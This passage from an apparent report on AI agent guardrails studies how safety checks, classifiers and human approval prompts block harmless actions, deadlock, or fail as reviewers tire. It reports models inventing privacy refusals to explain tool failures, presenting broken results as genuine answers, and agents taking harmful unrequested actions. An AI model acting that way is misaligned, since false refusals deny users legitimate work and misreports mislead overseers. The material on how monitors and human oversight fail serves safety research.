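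More specific rules also reduced false alarms. A general rule against unapproved payments fired on 44% of harmless banking runs. Limiting it to payees who had never appeared in the account's records lowered this to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, from many models, the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

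Kekatos and colleagues worked from recordings, so they could count how often the rules would have been triggered, but not how many tasks would have failed as a result. They consider the general rules suitable for picking out runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

Trained classifiers make a related mistake. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small guard model that judges an agent's actions before they run. They then examined by hand every error it made on their test sets and counted 307 false alarms.

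| Main cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious material that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor-quality work mistaken for danger | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised external action | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The second row includes cases where the agent acted harmlessly despite a malicious request. In one, a user asked an agent to publish a false claim about a company, and the agent published only verified data. The third row covers flaws that pose no danger, such as inefficient plans. This analysis is good evidence about why one model raises false alarms, but it cannot show how often they would occur in use, because the researchers chose the mix of safe and unsafe examples.

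A check can also test for the wrong thing. Suppose an agent lists old branches to delete, and a colleague then edits the description of one of them. Deleting that branch is no more dangerous than before, but a guard against outdated information may block the deletion because the description changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues compared three such guards on a real database, testing each with 1,600 harmless changes.

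- A guard that objected to any change anywhere in the system blocked 100% of the operations.
- A guard that objected if the record in question had changed blocked 80%.
- A guard that rechecked only the conditions that made the operation safe blocked none.

All three guards stopped every unsafe operation covered by the experiment's stated conditions. The 80% figure follows from the design, because the researchers made 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes affect the record. In a separate test with simulated traffic, the second guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. The experiment therefore helps compare the guards' precision, but a company would need to know its own mix of changes to predict its rate of false blocks.

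The precise guard depends on somebody listing the right conditions. It let through all five extra hazards that were missing from its list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five, because they flag changes without needing a listed reason why those changes matter.

Some apparent safety refusals are tool failures that the model wrongly attributes to privacy or security. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four chat models harmless requests for business records and made their tools fail silently, for example by returning an empty list with a success code. No rule restricted access to the records. Under a neutral prompt, the models invented a privacy or security reason for the failure in 1 of 396 valid runs. When the prompt also told them to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, they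 invented one in 15 of 380.

The exact multiple is unreliable because one more case under the neutral prompt would have halved it. The increase itself is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), though the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Nine of the 15 invented refusals concerned medical records. An operator who reads "I cannot access this due to privacy restrictions" in a log may look for an overly strict rule when the problem is a broken database connection. Counts of false blocks that rely on what agents tell users will include some of these cases. The models also misled users under the neutral prompt, presenting the empty or broken result as a genuine answer in 56.6% of runs.

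### Why test results seldom carry over to ordinary traffic

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four commercial guardrail products on 1,018 items from public collections of attacks and harmful prompts. They relabelled every item by hand and judged 166 of them harmless.

| Product | Harmful items blocked (of 852) | Harmless items blocked (of 166) |
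|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The researchers work for the company behind DKnownAI Guard, which ranked first, and they also decided which items counted as harmless. On harmless items, the best and worst products differ by only eight cases, too few to rank them with confidence.

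More importantly, all 166 harmless items came from collections of attacks, so they tend to resemble attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are far more common on such items than on ordinary data. Suppose 1% of a company's normal requests are this ambiguous, and a product blocks 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-block rate would be about 0.2%, a fiftieth of the rate in the test. A deliberately hard test set is useful for finding weaknesses and, if it is large enough, for comparing products on borderline cases, but it can't predict the overall rate unless we also know how common borderline cases are.

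Conversely, an easy test set can understate how often a check blocks harmless actions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that scan the text an agent reads for planted instructions. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. The AgentDojo flags were enough to stop 69.1% of tasks. Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, flagged 0% of the same outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Detectors that did badly on one agent benchmark generally did badly on the other, but results on ordinary prose did not carry over to tool outputs. A company can therefore learn more by testing a detector on a few hundred outputs from its own tools than from a vendor's figure for web pages.

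The false-block rate also depends on how cautious the operator makes the check. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard rated the severity of each action. When it blocked only actions at level 4, it stopped 3.55% of harmless episodes, and 19.63% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers rescored the same ratings to block anything at level 2 or above, it stopped 14.58% of harmless episodes, and 3.18% of attacks succeeded. Because a guard can lower its false-block rate by blocking less, that rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate at the same setting.

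Measuring how many tasks an agent still finishes avoids some of these problems, because it counts a block only if the agent fails to recover, but the result depends on the tasks. Zheng, Li and colleagues tested their guard with the same agent in three environments. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of harmless tasks with the guard and 89.7% without it. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7% with the guard. On AgentHarm, a benchmark built around malicious requests, completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Another guard, ShieldAgent, reduced it to 18.7%.

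## Can checks that are each reasonable leave an agent with nothing it may do?

Several checks can each apply a sensible rule correctly and together leave an agent unable to finish its task, or even to start it. A check can also block a harmless action because it misjudges the action or because its rule is too broad, but paralysis can occur without either fault.

### Two rules that deadlock

Suppose a company asks an agent to retire an old database by exporting a copy to an archive and deleting the customer records. Two checks apply.

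- The retention rule allows the agent to delete the records only after it has exported a backup.
- The privacy rule allows the agent to export nothing until it has deleted the customer records.

The retention rule requires the agent to export the data before deleting it, and the privacy rule requires it to delete the data before exporting it. The agent can comply with either rule alone, but under both it can do neither step, since each has to wait for the other. A more accurate classifier or a more capable agent would not help, because both checks already apply their rules correctly.

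Control engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Their theory of supervisory control models a system as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A supervisor is a program that decides, after each event, which events may come next. *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1988) shows when designers can split one large set of restrictions into parts and build a supervisor for each. When several supervisors run together, an event can occur only if all of them permit it, which is the all-must-approve rule.

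A supervisor is nonblocking if the system can always go on to complete a task, whatever has happened so far. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a survey from the following year, point out that two nonblocking supervisors may block when combined. They also give the exact condition that prevents this. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of complete event sequences that the two supervisors permit, and let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, from the empty sequence up to the complete ones. The two sets, which the theory calls languages, are nonconflicting if

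pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

Whenever both supervisors permit the start of a sequence of actions, there must be at least one way to complete it that both permit. Two nonblocking supervisors are nonblocking together if and only if their languages meet this condition.

For the database, write *e* for the export and *d* for the deletion, and count the task as complete when both have happened.

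| | Retention rule | Privacy rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sequences | *ed* | *de* | none |
| Beginnings | nothing yet, *e*, *ed* | nothing yet, *d*, *de* | nothing yet |

Both rules permit the state in which the agent has done nothing yet, but every way of completing the task from there breaks at least one of them, so the condition fails and the rules conflict.

The result depends on what counts as complete. If doing nothing were an acceptable outcome, the two rules would pass the test. Ramadge and Wonham note that languages never conflict if stopping is acceptable at every point in a permitted sequence. A company that writes down only what its agents must never do will therefore never find a conflict with this test. It also has to write down what counts as finished work, which is the liveness half of the specification.

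Some conflicts appear only after the agent has started. Suppose one rule requires the agent to lock a branch before deleting it and prevents anyone from adding work to a locked branch. Another forbids the agent to delete a branch until its owner has uploaded any unfinished work. If the owner uploads first, the agent can lock the branch and delete it. If the agent locks the branch first, the owner can no longer upload the work, so the agent can never delete the branch. An agent could do this job correctly many times before taking the steps in the wrong order.

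Designers can repair this kind of conflict by forbidding the steps that lead to a dead end, which in this case means forbidding the branch to be locked before the upload. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) describes the general method of combining the supervisors and removing every state from which no task can be completed. In the database example, this would remove everything, because no complete sequence of actions satisfies both rules. Someone has to change one of the rules, for instance by exempting encrypted backups from the ban on exports.

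### How hard is it to find conflicts in advance?

Testing a single supervisor for dead ends is quick, but testing several together can be very slow, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of supervisors. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) shows that there is probably no efficient method for all cases. Practical cases can be much easier, and the paper cites work in which ordinary computers checked several real systems with 100 million states.

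Separate checks can work well if their designers make sure they do not conflict. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts out of it, with rules about overflow, empty buffers and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules needed 96 states and 302 transitions. Once the engineers had established that they did not conflict, a set of small supervisors, one for each concern, gave exactly the same control and was far simpler to build.

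Another approach is to write rules in a form that cannot conflict. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) sets out properties of a system and its requirements that together guarantee this, which makes the slow test unnecessary. One property is that no two requirements restrict the same event. This is not enough by itself, because the database rules conflict even though one restricts only deletions and the other only exports.

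These methods need a complete list of possible events and exact rules about them. A company can supply both for its permission and data-protection rules, but not easily for a human reviewer or a classifier that judges what a user probably meant.

### Limits that no action can meet

Checks can also conflict over a single action, whatever the order of events. Besanson describes hard checks as regions of permitted actions, and an action may run only if it lies in the overlap of all the regions. That overlap can be empty. Suppose an agent orders stock at $10 a unit. One check requires orders of at least 500 units, to keep the shop from running out, and another caps each order at $4,000. Each check allows many orders, but 500 units cost $5,000, so no order satisfies both.

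Even if an agent still has some permitted actions, checks can block much of its work without making a mistake. Besanson ran 10,164 simulated purchasing decisions through checks on authority, budget and data quality. With deliberately tight budgets, the checks held 6,747 of them (66%), and the held orders were worth about six times as much as those that ran. The false-hold rate was zero because Besanson counted a hold as false only if the order was authorised, within budget and based on sound data. A company that tracked only this rate would not see that most of its purchasing had stopped.

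Robotics has a well-studied case of constraints that seem to leave no solution, which Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds and rejects any path that might lead to a collision. Once the crowd is complex enough, the robot rejects every path and stops, although people are walking through the same crowd without trouble.

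One cause of freezing is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach, so each person rules out a larger area at each future moment. Suppose a robot has to pass three people in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each person now rules out a strip 0.6 metres wide, which leaves 2.2 metres free. If the strips widen by 0.4 metres for each second of forecast, they are 1.4 metres wide after two seconds, and three of them can cover the whole corridor. Each person in effect holds a veto over the robot's path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes freezing to the combination of overly cautious predictions about individuals.

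Better forecasts of people's paths help a robot in sparse crowds, but they aren't enough in dense ones. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts. If a group is walking shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap to predict. People get through because others make room for them, and a planner that forecasts each person separately leaves this out. It therefore rejects every path as unsafe, including paths that would be safe because people would react to the robot.

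Trautman tested this in a university cafeteria over 488 runs. The cautious planner, which ignored cooperation, was less useful and also behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that allowed for cooperation. That planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A robot that finds no acceptable path may make a wild detour, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Modelling cooperation does not solve the problem when the robot cannot count on people to cooperate. According to *Frozone* (2020), freezing is hard to avoid completely above a certain crowd density unless they do.

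A check on a software agent can rest on a similar assumption. If it blocks the deletion of any branch that a colleague might still be using, it may block nearly all deletions. The agent could instead ask colleagues which branches they still use, which would leave fewer in doubt. Asking would take some of the colleagues' time, and whether it works as well here as in a cafeteria is untested.

### When any plausible theory can veto

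A single check can also cause paralysis. When it is unclear how the world works, a check may test an action against several theories and refuse it if any plausible one predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. That member may lose a vote, but if the committee uses its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the estimate can never be lower than the true risk.

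Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method keeps only the more probable ones. A theory stays in the set if its probability, given the data so far, is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The check rejects an action if any theory in the set puts the chance of harm above a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (initial probability of the true theory),

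then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set never falls below the true chance of harm.

This guarantee requires a very inclusive set of theories. The experiment used 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee would therefore need α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a theory about one twenty-thousandth as probable as its rivals combined could still stop an action.

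In the experiment, an agent chose among 10 actions for up to 25 rounds and tried to collect reward, but too large a reward in any round set off an explosion and ended the episode. The episode also ended if the check rejected all 10 actions. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a simpler check that averaged the theories' predictions.

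The experiment probably exaggerates how much reward is lost through caution, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately made high rewards the source of danger, to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety. The loss might be smaller where useful actions are mostly harmless. But the researchers list its size as an open problem, since even a very large data set may fit some simple theory that wrongly predicts harm from a harmless action.

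Refusal can also keep such a theory plausible. If the agent never takes the action, it never observes that the action was harmless, so the check blocks it again. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this by giving the agent a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. Because the agent ranks plans instead of vetoing them, it always has a best plan, even if that plan is poor.

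The agent defers to the mentor when its best worst-case value is zero, or when the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a randomly drawn pair of plausible models, one of the world and one of the mentor. The mentor's choices give the agent evidence about actions it would not have risked. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help with a probability that falls towards zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to cause a type of event that has never happened before.

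These results show that a very cautious agent need not stay paralysed forever, but not that anyone could build this one. The calculations are intractable in general, and the proofs assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers and that actual rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount. The second assumption ensures that the worst-case value is zero only finitely often, which rules out permanent dependence on the mentor. The proofs also describe long-run behaviour, whereas a company would want to know how many questions the mentor must answer before then. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

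### A blocked attempt that counts forever

Agent systems can also become paralysed because of how a check records violations. Suppose a check enforces the rule "the agent never requests a deletion without approval". The agent makes such a request and the check blocks it. Nothing is deleted, but the agent did make the request, so the rule remains broken whatever happens next. If the system blocks every action while any rule is broken, it will refuse everything the agent tries from then on, including the same deletion after the user approves it.

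*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) attributes this trap to confusing attempts with effects. A blocked request belongs in the audit log, but it changed nothing. Ferrando proposes judging each new request against completed actions. A separate monitor can keep the history of attempts for later review.

Resetting the check after every refusal is unsafe, though it looks simpler. It could erase the record that a colleague had withdrawn permission, and the agent could then delete the colleague's work. It could also erase a valid approval and cause another needless refusal. Designers sometimes want a lasting stop, and Ferrando suggests confining it to a task that is meant to be abandoned. Claude Code's limit of three consecutive denials is a milder version, because a user who is present can take over the decisions.

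Ferrando tested the remedy on an agent workflow for handling computer incidents. One monitor checked approvals and timing, and another checked the content of outgoing reports. Across seven scripted scenarios, the two monitors together blocked all 6 unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones, including safe requests that followed a refusal. The scenarios were small and no language model chose the actions, so the test shows that recovery is possible but doesn't measure how reliable it would be in daily use.

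A related experiment shows that missing evidence can cause the same paralysis. The agent obtained approval in one part of the system and sent its reports through another. When the approval monitor received events only from the second part, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. When it received all the events but not which incident each belonged to, it treated approval for one incident as approval for another and let through one of six unsafe reports. Ferrando proves that, in general, a check that cannot distinguish between two histories requiring different verdicts must get one of them wrong. A designer can make the check refuse in such cases, but some of the refusals will be mistakes that only better information could prevent.

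### Corrections that invalidate other verdicts

A check that can change an action can resolve some deadlocks, because a narrower version of the action may pass every check. But Besanson's theorem doesn't cover such a check, since the other checks may have evaluated the earlier version. In one of Besanson's simulated orders, a wrong unit price gave a total of 31.06, below a spending cap of 35.54. The data-quality check replaced the price with a trusted one, which raised the total to 40.02. A system that ran each check once, on the original order, would approve 31.06 and spend 40.02. If the wrong price is instead too high, the cap can block an order that would be acceptable at the correct price.

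Besanson's solution is to change first and then recheck:

1. The data-quality check examines the order and replaces any faulty value.
2. The system recalculates everything that depends on that value, such as the total cost.
3. If the order is now over budget, the budget check may reduce the quantity to the largest affordable amount, and the system recalculates again.
4. Every check judges the final version, and the most restrictive verdict wins.

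In a scenario built to expose the problem, judging each order only once let through 239 orders that broke a limit. With the recheck, no order that ran broke a limit in any of 30 repetitions. The scenario shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is in real companies.

The proof that the procedure is safe makes seven assumptions. Corrections must stop after a bounded number of steps, repeating a correction must change nothing further, and the replacement value must pass the data-quality check. The procedure must recalculate every dependent figure and run every check on the final version. Each check must always return the same verdict on the same input, which a classifier based on a language model may not do. Finally, nothing relevant can change between the last verdict and the action, but two agents that share a budget can each pass the final check before either spends the money.

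The replacement values can also be wrong. Besanson's system took them from earlier data that had passed the checks, but some of that data had errors that no check could detect. In one workflow, an average of 14.7 corrections per run relied on such a value. Waiting for three consistent readings before trusting a value reduced this to 0.2.

When two checks can both change an action, the outcome may depend on which runs first. Suppose an agent wants 50 units and has a budget of $100. The recorded price is $4, but the correct price is $2. If the system corrects the price first, all 50 units fit the budget. If it applies the budget first, it cuts the order to 25 units, and the later price correction does not restore the other 25. If the recorded price is instead too low, applying the budget first leaves the quantity unchanged, and the correction then pushes the order over budget. A final recheck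 would block that order, even though a smaller one could have gone ahead.

Besanson compared the two sequences on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets. The sequences gave different results in 86 combinations (35%), and in 150 of 200 further cases drawn from outside the grid. These rates depend on the values Besanson chose, so they do not predict how often a real system would be affected, but they do show that the order of corrections is part of a company's policy. Besanson sets a fixed order, with data quality before budget, and recommends that companies record the order and track any changes to it.

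Applying corrections in a fixed sequence is not enough if one correction can make another necessary again. Suppose one check rounds every purchase order up to a full pallet and another cuts it back to fit the budget. If a full pallet costs more than the budget allows, each correction undoes the other, and there is never a final version to check. Besanson's assumptions exclude such loops, and the general case remains unsolved. A limit on the number of corrections would end the loop, but the system would still have to refuse the purchase order or pass it to a person.

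## What happens when checks send people more requests than they can review?

Passing a decision to a person settles it only if that person has time to decide. Suppose a developer supervises four agents and each asks for approval every two minutes, for a total of 120 requests an hour. If reviewing a request properly takes one minute, each hour's requests take two hours to review. The developer must either spend less time on each request, which eventually means rubber-stamping, or let requests build up while the agents wait.

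Whether reviewers rubber-stamp requests or build up a backlog depends mostly on how easy it is to approve them. A developer who wants the work finished and can simply click "Yes" will usually do so to clear the requests. Backlogs are more likely where only a limited group of trained staff may answer.

### Why people stop reading prompts

One cause of careless approval is habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held attention better. An agent's approval prompts look nearly the same every time, apart from the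 command inside them.

Even people who are not tired miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, an artificial version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

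Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect. But when Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had been answering "nothing there" before they could stop themselves. Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. Many approval prompts don't allow corrections, because the command runs as soon as the user approves it.

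The effect also holds for experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

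These percentages come from images, so they don't predict results for commands, but escalation can easily create the same low prevalence. If the five checks in the earlier example escalated the 970 actions they stopped instead of blocking them, only about 1% of the requests sent to the reviewer would be dangerous, which is the lowest prevalence Wolfe and colleagues tested.

In a follow-up from 2007, Wolfe's group concluded that rarity does not make people worse at telling targets from other objects. It makes them demand more evidence before they report one. Up to a point, this is sensible. Call the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence the number of times likelier it is to appear with a dangerous action than with a harmless one. If a fraction *r* of actions is dangerous, a reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should reject an action when

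likelihood ratio > [(1 − r)/r] × (harm of a false block / harm of a missed danger).

When *r* falls from 1/2 to 1/100, the right-hand side becomes 99 times as large. A reviewer should therefore approve more readily when danger is rare, unless a missed danger is enough worse than a false block to offset the rarity. With agents it often is, but people form habits from the cases they see most often, even when rarer ones would do more harm. Wolfe's group tried several ways of making volunteers more suspicious. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked.

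### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested approval prompts before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

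The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the classifier had each held a veto, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers rejected six of them. They would have rejected about 16 if they had caught these at the same rate as the other commands, so the commands the classifier missed tended to be ones that people missed too. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

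Testers also did worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study is large and leaves little doubt that people in this situation approve most of what they are shown. But the testers were working in somebody else's test environment, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose own files it would delete. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for real work. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so the testers' false-block rate is unknown.

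The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Habituation is a likely explanation, but to measure it the vendor would have had to time the swap at random and account for testers who never reached 50 prompts. The swapped commands may also have been easier for a classifier to recognise than the harmful actions agents really propose. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

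Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's safety systems flagged sessions from May and June 2026, and a model graded the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flag a different share of sessions in each mode.

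People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

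The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Compared with that group, people who judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more, and the model blocked 14.5 points more. Individual approval therefore did at least as well as automated review, although the gap is too small to rank them.

The low-prevalence effect could explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's testers, since 39% of the actions in Yan's study should have been rejected and no participant reviewed more than 18 actions. Yan's participants also practised on examples first and read descriptions in plain language. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

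Fewer prompts do not guarantee closer reading, which complicates any simple account of fatigue. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still let more excessive actions through. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

### How users deal with the flood

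Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if 1 in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action. Anthropic's better argument is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to object. That comparison is imperfect too, because users may reject a plan as a matter of taste but seldom have a reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

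To know whether its reviewers are reading the requests, an organisation has to test them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends slipping known-bad requests into the normal stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. These tests would also expose reviewers to dangerous requests more often, much like the practice sessions that helped Wolfe's volunteers.

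Many users deal with the prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic published these figures, the rules as of June 2026:

| What users of Claude Code do | Share |
|---|---|
| Have written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allow every shell command | 5% |
| Allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent | 43% |
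| Have used the mode that skips prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Start with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule that allows any Python program approves each one in advance, without review. A company that counts the human reviewer as one of its four checks may therefore have only three in practice.

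*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, which the paper attributes to users otherwise having to answer hundreds of prompts per session. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the proportion doesn't show how risky the setting is.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install software, allows whatever code is in the file to run, but the prompt shows none of it. Reading such a prompt closely would not help, so some of what looks like carelessness may be a reasonable response.

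Developers also seem to review code more carefully than they review agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes a branch or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

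Surveyed developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved requests without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts of their habits, so it cannot establish the reason.

A history of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a tool turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission, it could keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

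### A model of a tiring reviewer

If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more actions for review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets it run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the guard escalates it and the reviewer misses it.

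The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ:

R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

When the reviewer's capacity, *C*, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% after 65 requests and stays there.

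Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or a block, and tried every threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

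In every row, the best rate lies well below 100%. Under the formula, an extra request early in the day pushes all the later ones back by one place, and the 40 that fall in the declining stretch each lose 2 percentage points of reliability. Their combined loss is 0.8, the same as if one request had dropped from perfect review to the 20% floor. So in a long enough stream, an early escalation helps only if the action is at least 0.8 times as likely to be dangerous as the average action in that stretch. This threshold does not depend on how rare danger is overall, because rarity lowers the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

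By this reasoning, a permission prompt for reading an ordinary file does more harm than good if a more dangerous action comes later. The model supports cutting the escalations that the guard scores as safest, rather than cutting at random, so the benefit depends on how accurate those scores are.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. That assumption nearly guarantees a best rate below 100%. The assumed reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The model also omits any recovery in reliability after a break or a night's sleep. Because Turan chose hard cases, two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so the percentages in the table would not apply to normal work.

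The general argument is more reliable than those numbers. If fatigue caused the testers' decline from 17% to 5%, an extra early prompt would lower their rate on one later request by 12 percentage points, and the threshold would be 0.12/0.17, or about 0.7 instead of 0.8. Nobody has yet published a curve fitted to people who review agent actions over days or weeks.

Such a curve would also have to allow for losses that rest does not repair. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision needs. They draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The paper's evidence comes mainly from other kinds of automation and from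 studies of chatbots and coding assistants, so applying its argument to approval prompts is a plausible extrapolation.

### When requests wait

A reviewer who refuses to hurry creates a queue. Suppose the reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour, at an assumed average of one minute each, and agents send 75. The backlog then grows by 15 requests every hour. In general, if λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, then after *t* hours

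backlog = (λ − μ)t, and a new request waits (λ − μ)t/μ hours.

After an eight-hour day, 120 requests are waiting and a new one will wait two hours. The wait keeps growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

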